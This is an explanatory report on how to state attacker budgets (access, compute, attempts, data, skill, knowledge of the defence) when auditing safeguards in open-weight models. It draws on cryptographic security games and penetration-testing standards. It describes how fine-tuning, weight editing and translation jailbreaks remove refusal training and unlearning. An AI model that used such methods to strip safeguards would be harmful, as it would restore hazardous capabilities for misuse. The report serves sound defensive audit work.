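# How to specify attacker budgets when auditing safety mitigations in released open-weight models

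## What an audit of a released model tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. Most releases leave out the training data and code, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) prefers "open-weight" to the looser "open source". For example, Inkling, released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, and running it takes a cluster of chips with at least 2 terabytes of memory, or 600 gigabytes for a compressed version, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

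A safeguard here is a property that a developer trains into a model to prevent harmful use. An audit measures how well that property holds against someone trying to remove it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and withdraw the model, but these protections don't apply to downloaded copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable external filters, and that nobody can recall the copies. The only protections left are those the developer built into the weights, which an attacker can also change. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends that auditors get full access to a model, since sending it inputs and reading its outputs does not reveal what it could do after modification.

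### Fine-tuning, steps and batches

The commonest modification is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on chosen data. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token of the training text more accurately. The software takes a small group of examples (a batch), computes the average prediction error on it (the loss), and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces this loss. One such update is a step:

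new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the batch

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The number of examples a model has processed equals steps times batch size. Ten thousand examples take 1,250 steps in batches of 8, but only about 156 in batches of 64. Going over the same examples a second time doubles the steps without adding new data. "Ten thousand examples" and "ten thousand steps" can therefore describe very different amounts of training.

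Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small correction. Most of the weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% as many. LoRA mostly saves memory, because the computer must still run the whole model at every training step. Tse and colleagues associate LoRA with skilled developers who have a single machine, and full fine-tuning with professional teams.

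Tampering attacks change a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). They include fine-tuning the model, editing or deleting selected weights, and merging the model with another one.

### Three safeguards

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. The model then declines to help but still has the knowledge needed to help. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusal cannot count as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release, because users can train it away.

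Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. The developer takes a finished model and trains it to lose a body of knowledge or the influence of certain data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this with a method called CUT, also known as RMU, which minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. The second penalises drift from the original activations on harmless text (Wikipedia articles), and α sets the balance between the two. It is an open question how much knowledge such training removes and how much it only hides. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. So few examples can hardly have retaught the subject, so the model must have still had the knowledge.

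The earliest mitigation is filtering the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. If a developer removes hazardous documents beforehand, the model never learns from them. One reason to expect this to work in biology, according to Thinking Machines, is that much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily reason out. The company adds that a capable enough model might still re-derive some of it.

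Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has produced models that durably lack knowledge of whole scientific domains, but has done little to reduce general tendencies such as toxicity or to remove knowledge of narrow topics. One implementation failed on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering also helps little when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them with a textbook or a scientific paper in its input.

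### Two claims that share the name "unlearning"

Li and colleagues trace early unlearning methods to data protection rules in Europe and California. Most of those methods aimed to erase specific samples or facts. A developer who uses unlearning this way claims that the model behaves as if it had been trained without particular data, such as one patient's record. When unlearning is used for safety, the claim is instead that a dangerous ability is gone, wherever it came from.

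Either claim can be true while the other is false. A developer might erase every trace of one virologist's papers from a model without reducing its knowledge of virology, since thousands of other documents contain the same information. Conversely, a model might lose all useful knowledge of virology and still reveal that a certain patient's file was in its training data.

The two claims also imply different attackers. A privacy attacker wants to learn whether a given record was in the training data, or what the record contained. This attacker may already have a candidate record and look for small signs that the model was trained on it, such as unusually confident predictions. Fine-tuning the model on that record would be pointless, because it would create those same signs. A safety attacker wants a model that has the ability, whether it was left over in the weights or learned from new data.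 Fine-tuning on related material is therefore the obvious thing for this attacker to try.

Benchmarks also differ in which claim they test. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses both kinds. MUSE measures, among other things, how exactly a model can still reproduce passages from the Harry Potter novels or BBC News. WMDP measures whether it can still answer questions about hazardous subjects. A good result on MUSE is no evidence for the safety claim. From here on, this report focuses on the safety claim and discusses the privacy claim only where its methods are useful.

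### Two measures: WMDP-Bio and StrongREJECT

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues had experts write, at a cost of more than $200,000. Their paper reports 4,157 questions. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a public set of 3,668, including about 1,270 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

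The benchmark is called a "proxy" because it leaves out the most dangerous material and covers knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of that material. To check that scores on the proxy track the more dangerous knowledge, the researchers also tested models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to be of much help, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since answering questions is very different from planning and carrying out laboratory work.

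CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues reasonably describe the biology result as near random, but it is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. On 1,270 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so 29.3% is more than three standard errors above chance. About a tenth of the original margin over chance remained before anyone attacked the model.

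StrongREJECT measures willingness to help as well as the quality of the help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 requests that the major developers forbid, in six categories such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods. A second language model grades each answer, and the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no useful content. An answer with 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88.

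An attack's measured success can depend more on the grading rule than on the attack itself. Souly and colleagues compared automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the StrongREJECT grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an even wider spread for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. The success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% with a grader that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 reviewed answers had only translated the request back into English.

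StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so a high score shows compliance but is weak evidence of rare expertise, which WMDP-Bio is meant to test. The direction of the scale also varies between publications. The Inkling model card lists 98.6% under StrongREJECT, which can hardly be a harm score and is presumably the share of requests that the model handled safely.

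Neither measure is enough without a check on general ability. Souly and colleagues found that the tricks people use to get past refusals tend to make the model less capable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The auditor has to set a success condition of this type, defined by a measured result, before the attack begins.

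### Why the result depends on the budget

Li and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the knowledge after CUT, using an automated search for an input that would make the model answer correctly. On the original version of a 34-billion-parameter model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 rounds. On the unlearned version, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 rounds, which took more than seven hours on one high-end chip. They tried only one question from each of two subjects, but they took the result as a sign of resilience. The test covered an attacker who can search for inputs but cannot change the weights, which suited their purpose because they had in mind companies that serve models through an interface. The ten-example result concerns an attacker who can retrain the model. Both findings can be correct, because whether this unlearning method resists attack depends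 on what the attacker can do.

The same problem occurs across the field. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of defences often report resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams test these defences, the best last only around several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens.

The first figure is in examples and the second is in steps, so the apparent overstatement by a factor of ten or a hundred may be partly a difference in units. At a batch size of 32, ten thousand examples take 313 steps, which agrees with the second figure. Units probably don't explain the whole gap, because Casper and colleagues also cite cases in which a safeguard held against one form of tampering but failed against another, and they note that results are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Nobody can say how much of the gap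 is real without the batch size and the other settings.

Published tests are also scarce. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned some curation of training data for safety, and none mentioned training for resistance to tampering. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight release with published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release, which OpenAI described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Thinking Machines has since published such tests for Inkling and its smaller sibling. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models provide. But neither the company's post nor its model card gives the number of steps, the amount of data or the computing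 power used, so readers cannot judge how hard the testers tried.

With enough fine-tuning on enough data, Casper and colleagues write, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, an audit cannot establish that a safeguard is unbreakable, only what breaking it takes. A single number will not express that. Even where a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may need only minutes and tens of dollars of computing, while the right training data could be hard to get, or easy; Casper and colleagues consider this unclear. The attacker budget is therefore a list of separate quantities, and an audit has to state each of them:

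- access: what the attacker can read, change or switch off in the model and the system around it;
- compute: how much training or searching the attacker can afford, in steps, tokens or FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit in which engineers count computing work);
- attempts: how many sampled answers, candidate prompts or whole training runs the attacker may try before keeping the best;
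- data: which examples the attacker has, how many, and how close they are to the knowledge or behaviour that the safeguard suppresses;
- skill: what the attacker can do without help, from running a published tool to devising a new method;
- knowledge of the defence: whether the attacker knows which safeguard the developer used and how it works, and can design the attack around it.

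## How cryptography states an attacker's limits

In cryptography too, a security claim only makes sense together with a limit on the attacker, because someone with unlimited computing power could break almost any cipher by trying every key. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first formal definitions of secure encryption in the 1980s, and since then cryptographers have written that limit into the definition. The definition usually describes a game whose rules specify what the attacker gets and what counts as a break.

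### A security game, step by step

A game has two players. The challenger runs the encryption scheme honestly, and the adversary, which can be any program, tries to break it. The standard example is the indistinguishability game, which Keeler and Smyth (2026) set out in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting:

1. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
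2. The challenger generates a key.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b (0 or 1), encrypts the message m_b and hands over the resulting ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses b.
5. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

The adversary's task looks easy, since it wrote both messages and only has to say which one was encrypted. If no adversary can do even that, then no adversary can learn anything useful about a message from its ciphertext. For example, an enemy who already knows that a telegram reads either "attack" or "defend" cannot tell which if the cipher passes this test. The messages have equal length because a longer message usually produces a longer ciphertext.

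Keeler and Smyth stress that a game is a probability experiment and that nobody needs to carry it out. The important quantity is how often the adversary would win over all the random choices of key and coin.

A blind guesser wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better than that an adversary does. This is its advantage:

Adv = Pr[adversary answers 1 when b = 1] − Pr[adversary answers 1 when b = 0]

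An adversary that always answers 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. With a fair coin, the advantage equals 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1, so an adversary that guesses right 58% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16.

### Changing only the access

In the game above, the adversary sees a single ciphertext. Real attackers often get more, and cryptographers model this extra access with oracles. An oracle is a service that answers one kind of request, such as "encrypt this", without showing the key. Each request is called a query.

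*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) defines two forms of attack. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary submits as many pairs of messages as its limits allow and gets back the encryption of the left or the right one, always according to the same secret bit. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it can also submit ciphertexts and get back their decryptions, but it may not request the decryption of a ciphertext that it received from the encryption oracle, since that would reveal the secret bit. The key generation, the winning condition and the formula for the advantage are the same in both.

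This difference in access can determine whether a scheme is secure. Bellare and colleagues proved that counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, withstands chosen-plaintext attacks if the cipher inside it is good. They also noted that simple attacks defeat it, and the two other modes they studied, once the adversary can request decryptions. Counter mode combines the message with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The adversary can therefore read a message with one decryption query. It flips a bit of the ciphertext, requests the decryption of the altered version (which the rules allow), and flips that bit back in the result.

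Security definitions can set an attacker's level of access precisely. For elections, Keeler and Smyth favour a definition that lets the adversary submit a single batch of ciphertexts for decryption. This matches the count, when the authority decrypts all the submitted ballots together.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

Cryptographers limit the adversary's computing in two ways. The older one is asymptotic. The scheme has a security parameter κ, typically the length of the key. It is secure if every adversary whose running time is at most some polynomial in κ, such as κ³, wins with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. "Negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in κ, as 2^−κ does.

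This definition is convenient because it doesn't depend on the details of any computer. But it describes what happens as keys grow and gives no assurance about a particular key size. In November 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the type of mathematics behind several new encryption standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. At the smallest sizes in the standards, however, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much worse than older attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears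 only when one dimension of the problem, its degree, is extremely large. The standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024.

The asymptotic form is not useful for auditing a released model. The developer publishes one model, or a few sizes of it, and no known setting makes a safeguard exponentially harder to remove as the setting increases.

Concrete security replaces "any polynomial" with numbers. Bellare and colleagues define an advantage function, the largest advantage that any adversary can reach with given resources. A security claim then has the form "no adversary that runs for time t and makes q queries has an advantage greater than ε." They also count the volume of text that the adversary sees, and they count decryption queries separately from encryption queries. Earlier work had left these quantities out because an adversary can't make more queries than it has time for. Bellare and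 colleagues object that the resources are very different in practice, because obtaining genuine message-ciphertext pairs is usually harder than computing on one's own machine. They also add the size of the adversary's program to its running time, so a program that carries an enormous table of ready-made answers is counted as having a long running time.

Their result for cipher block chaining (CBC), then the most popular mode, shows why the separation matters. CBC cuts a message into blocks of l bits. Even if the underlying cipher is perfect, an adversary that sees n blocks can gain an advantage of up to roughly n²/2^l. For DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the bound after 2^22 blocks (about 34 megabytes) is 2^44/2^64, or about one in a million. After 2^32 blocks (about 34 gigabytes), it reaches 1 and no assurance is left. With 128-bit blocks, the bound after 2^32 blocks is 2^−64. Running time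 doesn't appear in this term, so an attacker with a modest computer and a lot of intercepted traffic is in a better position than one with a supercomputer and very little traffic. A budget stated only in computing time would not reflect this difference.

### Bits of security

Engineers often express a concrete claim as one number. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. If an attacker can only find a 128-bit key by trial, trying every key takes about 3.4 × 10^38 trials, or about ten trillion years on a machine that tests 10^18 keys a second. The measure also covers attackers who stop early. Someone who makes 2^80 trials finds the key with probability 2^−48, and dividing the effort by the probability gives 2^128 again.

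Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so bits make it easy to compare attacks that need very different amounts of work. Suppose a fine-tuning run of 10^18 FLOP removes a safeguard. That is about 2^60 operations, or roughly 17 minutes on a chip that performs 10^15 per second. The safeguard would then have at most 60 bits of security, which no cryptographer would accept for a new cipher. But bits measure only computation and leave out other limits, such as how much data the attacker can collect. For example, CBC encryption with 64-bit blocks weakens after 34 gigabytes of traffic, however long the key is.

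### Kerckhoffs's principle

A definition must also state what the adversary knows. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs included among his requirements for military ciphers that the method must not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system." Only the key should have to be secret. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that this matters in practice because enemies do learn methods, through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. Users can replace a leaked key in moments, but replacing a leaked method takes years.

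An auditor who follows this principle assumes that the attacker knows which safeguard the developer used. The principle also relies on a secret key, but a released model has none. The attacker has everything needed to run or change the model, and the only obstacle is the work of changing it. Hash functions are therefore a closer comparison than ciphers. A hash function condenses any file to a short fingerprint. Anyone can run it, it contains no secret, and its security depends on how much work it takes to find two files with the same fingerprint.

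### A game for unlearning

Researchers have already applied the game format to unlearning, but for the privacy claim, not the safety claim. Many researchers test a model after unlearning with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given record was in the model's training data. They take the attack's low accuracy as a sign of success. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, argue that this accuracy is misleading and propose a game in its place.

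The challenger randomly splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets, applies the unlearning method to the forget set, and gives the adversary access to the resulting model. A secret coin flip determines whether the adversary receives records from the forget set or the test set, and the adversary has to say which. The model was trained on the forget set, whose influence unlearning is supposed to remove, but never on the test set. After perfect unlearning, the adversary could not use the model to tell the two sets apart. The advantage is again the difference between two answer rates, here averaged over all possible splits of the data. Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as 1 minus the largest advantage of any efficient adversary. A model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone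 scores exactly 1, because it was trained on neither the forget set nor the test set.

Their small worked example shows what goes wrong with raw accuracy. There are six records, A to F, half of them in the forget set. The attack estimates the probability that each record belongs to the forget set and answers "forgotten" at 0.5 or above. On a retrained model it gives this answer for A, E and F, which can only be a quirk of the attack, since the model has seen none of the six. Two flawed unlearning methods leave traces, which raise the attack's estimates for records in the forget set by 0.1 and 0.2. Working through both ways of assigning the records gives these results:

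| Method | Accuracy if A, B and C are the forget set | Accuracy if D, E and F are the forget set | Advantage over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 33% | 67% | 0 |
| Flawed method (+0.1) | 50% | 67% | 1/6 |
| Worse method (+0.2) | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |

An auditor who drew D, E and F would see three identical scores. Subtracting the retrained model's accuracy as a baseline wouldn't help, because all three differences would be zero. The SWAP test, as Tu and colleagues call it, runs the attack twice with the forget and test sets exchanged, which cancels the quirk and ranks the methods correctly. The exchange has to be exact, because with two random splits that overlap, an adversary could store a table of the records that fall on the same side both times, ignore the model and reach an advantage of 1, even against retraining.

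The experiments used small image classifiers that were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and then unlearned 10% of the training images. Retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method 0.888. Two methods that adjust only the network's final layer scored 0.574 and 0.576, no better than the 0.587 of a model that had unlearned nothing. The conventional measure is based directly on the attack's performance, with higher scores meaning better unlearning. On that measure, the model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.380, higher than every method except retraining. The best approximate method scored 0.244.

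The score of 0.587 corresponds to an advantage of 0.413, or about 71% correct guesses, against a model from which nothing had been removed. Tu and colleagues attribute this limited success partly to the weakness of current attacks, which judge each record on its own. An adversary who knew that several pictures came from the same web page could pool the evidence. The definition refers to the best of all efficient adversaries, but the experimenters could run only the few that exist. The measured advantage is therefore a lower limit on the true one, and the quality scores are probably too high.

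They also prove an upper limit on the advantage of any adversary, however powerful, when the unlearned model is provably close to a retrained one, for instance because the developer added noise during training to mask the influence of each example. If p measures how much influence gets through, the advantage is at most about 2 × (1 − 2/(e^p + 1)). Advantage cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the limit is informative only when p is less than about 1.1. The CIFAR-10 experiments used values of 50 and above, because stricter settings reduced accuracy too much, so the limit did not constrain the advantage there. The scores fell as p rose, as the theory suggests, but this trend does not confirm the limit itself.

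### A game for recovering a removed ability

The safety claim needs a different game because the attacker may retrain the model and wants an ability rather than a record. The following version is constructed for illustration and is not an established definition. Its two parameters are the attacker budget B and a success condition, which requires the model to score at least τ on the removed subject and keep at least a share γ of its original general ability.

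1. The challenger applies the safeguard to a model, which gives the release candidate M, and draws a secret set of test questions on the removed subject.
2. The challenger gives the adversary M and everything else that B allows.
3. The adversary modifies M in any way it likes within B and returns one model, M′.
4. The challenger tests M′ on the secret questions and on a test of general ability.
5. The adversary wins if M′ scores at least τ on the secret questions and keeps at least the share γ of M's general ability.

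The questions have to be secret because, for any fixed test, some short program prints the answers. The adversary's training data must not contain the questions either. This rule has the same purpose as the ban on decrypting the challenge ciphertext.

Blind guessing is a poor baseline here, since an adversary with good enough data could teach the subject to a model that had never learned it. A better comparison is a reference model R, similar in size and general ability, whose developer never trained it on the subject:

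Adv(A, B) = Pr[A wins starting from M] − Pr[A wins starting from R]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor sets τ at 55% and γ at 95%. The budget is full access to the weights, 1,000 steps at batch size 32, and 5,000 documents. The auditor runs the game 20 times from each model with fresh random seeds and questions, and the adversary wins 18 times from M and 4 times from R. The estimated advantage is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.11, so most of the adversary's success comes from something left in M. If the adversary had won 18 times from both, the estimated advantage would be zero and the documents would have been enough on their own. A zero advantage wouldn't make the release safe, because the attacker would still end up with the ability. An auditor should therefore report both probabilities and their difference.

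A safeguard meets the definition if Adv(A, B) is at most ε for every adversary A within budget B, a condition nobody can check by experiment.

### What carries over to an audit

Cryptography's explicit parameters carry over easily to audits of open-weight models. So does the "for every adversary" form, even though an auditor can't prove such a claim. This form prevents a developer from defining security as resistance to a particular list of attacks. If someone later finds an unlisted attack that stays within the budget and meets the success condition, the claim was false.

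Cryptographers support claims about an attacker's limits with reductions, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. Keeler and Smyth sketch one for a voting scheme. Suppose program A can tell which of two votes an encrypted ballot contains. Program B, which is trying to break the underlying encryption, submits A's two votes as its own pair of messages. It receives an encryption of one of them, gives this to A as a ballot, and repeats A's guess as its own. B then breaks the encryption as often as A breaks the secrecy of the ballot, so A can't exist if the encryption is sound.

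No such argument exists for refusal training, unlearning or data filtering as developers practise them. It would have to show that anyone who restores the ability in fewer than, say, 10,000 steps could also solve a well-known hard problem. There is some reason to expect that restoring the ability is easy, since attackers use the same training methods that developers have spent years making efficient. Removing a safeguard also never has to cost much more than the model cost its developer, because the attacker could train a comparable model from scratch without the safeguard. Encryption has no comparable limit, since a message that takes a fraction of a second to encrypt may take an attacker trillions of years to decrypt.

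Without a reduction, an audit can only report on the attacks that the auditor tried. Let C be the smallest budget with which any possible attack could break the safeguard. If c is the smallest budget with which an attack succeeded in the audit, then C ≤ c. If every attack failed within the audit's budget, the auditor still has no lower bound on C, because an untried attack might succeed with a tenth of the resources. New attacks can only lower the known upper bound, as happened with the defences that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

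The bound also applies only to the combination of resources the attack used. An attack that succeeds with 500 steps and 5,000 documents might fail with 500 steps and 50 documents.

### Cryptography also rests on failed attacks

A cryptographer might reply that this contrast overstates cryptography's certainty. Reductions end in problems that nobody has proved to be hard. People only suspect that these problems are difficult, and someone could find a fast solution tomorrow, as the blogger benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, in the statement's words, "have always existed".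 Attacking those systems therefore took less effort than the best published attacks had suggested, possibly for decades. Bits of security, too, are based on the best known attack, so they give only an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs.

Neither cryptography nor research on model safeguards can observe how many resources the best possible attack would need. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts this and argues that confidence has to come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny. Cryptographic schemes get far more of that scrutiny than safeguards do. Because of reductions, thousands of schemes depend on a few problems, and every failed attempt to solve one of those problems is evidence for all the schemes built on it. Safeguards have no such shared foundation. A failed attack on one model's unlearning is weak evidence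 about another model or another method, so each audit starts almost from the beginning. Safeguards also have a worse record, since outside teams who test published ones often break them.

Cryptographers also leave much larger margins. An attack a million times faster than the best known one would reduce the security of a 128-bit scheme by about 20 bits, and the machine that tests 10^18 keys a second would still need about ten million years to break it. If a safeguard withstands 10,000 fine-tuning steps, an attack 100 times more efficient needs only 100, which almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can run.

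Repair is also easier in cryptography, though not in every respect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, but nobody can update copies of a model that are already on other people's computers. Encrypted messages that an attacker has recorded can't be updated either, so engineers have been quicker to replace encryption than digital signatures.

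If failed attacks are the only evidence, their value depends on how hard the attackers tried. In its statement on the lattice results, CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Auditors of released models could publish the same information. A failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence if the auditor ran one published script for an afternoon, but much stronger if a skilled team spent three months designing attacks for that particular safeguard.

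## How penetration testing and product certification rate attackers

Long before anyone released a language model, security engineers had to report how hard testers tried to break a system. In a penetration test, the owner of a system asks people to attack it under agreed conditions. In product certification, a laboratory examines a product such as a smartcard or a firewall, and a certification body decides whether the product withstands attackers of a stated strength.

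### Fixing the attacker before a penetration test

The US government's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) advises organisations to plan a test like any other project. The plan covers the assets to attack, the threats that matter, the scope, the resources, the timetable and what counts as success. More detailed limits go into the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards agency that published the guide, defines as detailed guidelines and constraints on how testers carry out a test, set before it starts. For example, the rules might name which servers testers may attack, forbid anything that could interrupt payments, and tell testers to stop once they can read customer records.

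Most tests also have a time box, a fixed number of days after which the testers stop and write their report. Scarfone and colleagues point out that real attackers can take as long as they need and also use techniques that organisations avoid for fear of crashing their own systems. Auditors of an open-weight model are still short of time, but the difference in techniques mostly disappears because they attack their own copy and have no live service to protect.

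The plan also sets the attacker's starting point. An external tester starts outside the organisation's network with public information, while an internal tester starts inside it, usually with an ordinary user's rights and sometimes with an administrator's. If the same people do both tests, Scarfone and colleagues recommend doing the external one first, so that the testers don't bring inside knowledge to it. Similarly, if one team in a model audit plays both an attacker who knows the defence and one who doesn't, it makes sense to start with the one who doesn't.

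Penetration testers classify tests by how much the tester knows beforehand. In a black-box test, the tester knows only what an outsider could find out. In a white-box test, the tester has the full design and code, and a grey-box test falls in between. Releasing a model's weights gives every attacker white-box knowledge of the finished model, but their knowledge of how the developer made it may still be grey-box if the training data and code stay private.

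### Fixed-time evaluation

Certifiers can also set the testers' effort in advance. CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the European standard EN 17640, provides components that the designers of a certification scheme combine into their own procedure. The designers first assess the risks in their field, then decide how strong an attacker each of the EU's three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high) should cover. They choose the evaluation tasks for each level and set parameters such as the number of days for a task. At the basic level, evaluators must review the product's security functions, but searching for known vulnerabilities is only recommended. That search becomes compulsory at the substantial level, and penetration testing becomes compulsory at the high level.

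A manufacturer then knows roughly what an evaluation will cost, and products in the same scheme get similar effort. But CEN notes that a fixed-time scheme can probably not deal with the two strongest of its four classes of attacker, Moderate and High. Evaluators would need detailed documentation to keep up with such attackers. (The EU's "high" assurance level and a "High" attacker are different things, despite the name.)

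A two-week audit of a model also gives auditors too little time, but documentation can make up for some of the shortfall. If the developer tells the auditors which documents it filtered out of the training data, they can start by looking for replacements instead of first having to discover what is missing.

### Attack potential

The four classes of attacker come from attack potential, a scoring method in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). This is the evaluation manual of an international standard for certifying security products. The values below are from the 2022 edition. ISO (2026) published a new edition in May 2026, and anyone certifying a product should take the values from the edition their scheme uses.

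Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points:

- **Elapsed time** is the time an attacker needs to notice the weakness, develop a method and carry it out.
- **Expertise** is general knowledge of the type of product and of attack methods. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if different steps need experts from clearly separate fields.
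- **Knowledge of the product** covers information about this particular product. Restricted information circulates under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive information stays within certain teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical information.
- **Window of opportunity** measures how much access the attack needs, including the risk of detection and the number of copies of the product. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred.
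- **Equipment** is standard if it is readily available and specialised if an attacker can get it without undue effort (the manual's examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the internet). Bespoke equipment is made to order, restricted or very expensive.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
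| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluators list the possible attacks, score each on paper, and test those whose outcome is in doubt. The successful attack with the fewest points determines the product's rating:

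| Points of the cheapest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to | Highest test level passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The second and third columns are easy to confuse. If the lowest-scoring successful attack scores 21, it requires a High attacker, so the product resists only Moderate attackers and fails at AVA_VAN.5, the strictest level. Other attacks that failed or would have scored higher don't change this result. An attacker can often replace time with expertise or equipment, so evaluators also have to compare these combinations and use the one with the lowest score.

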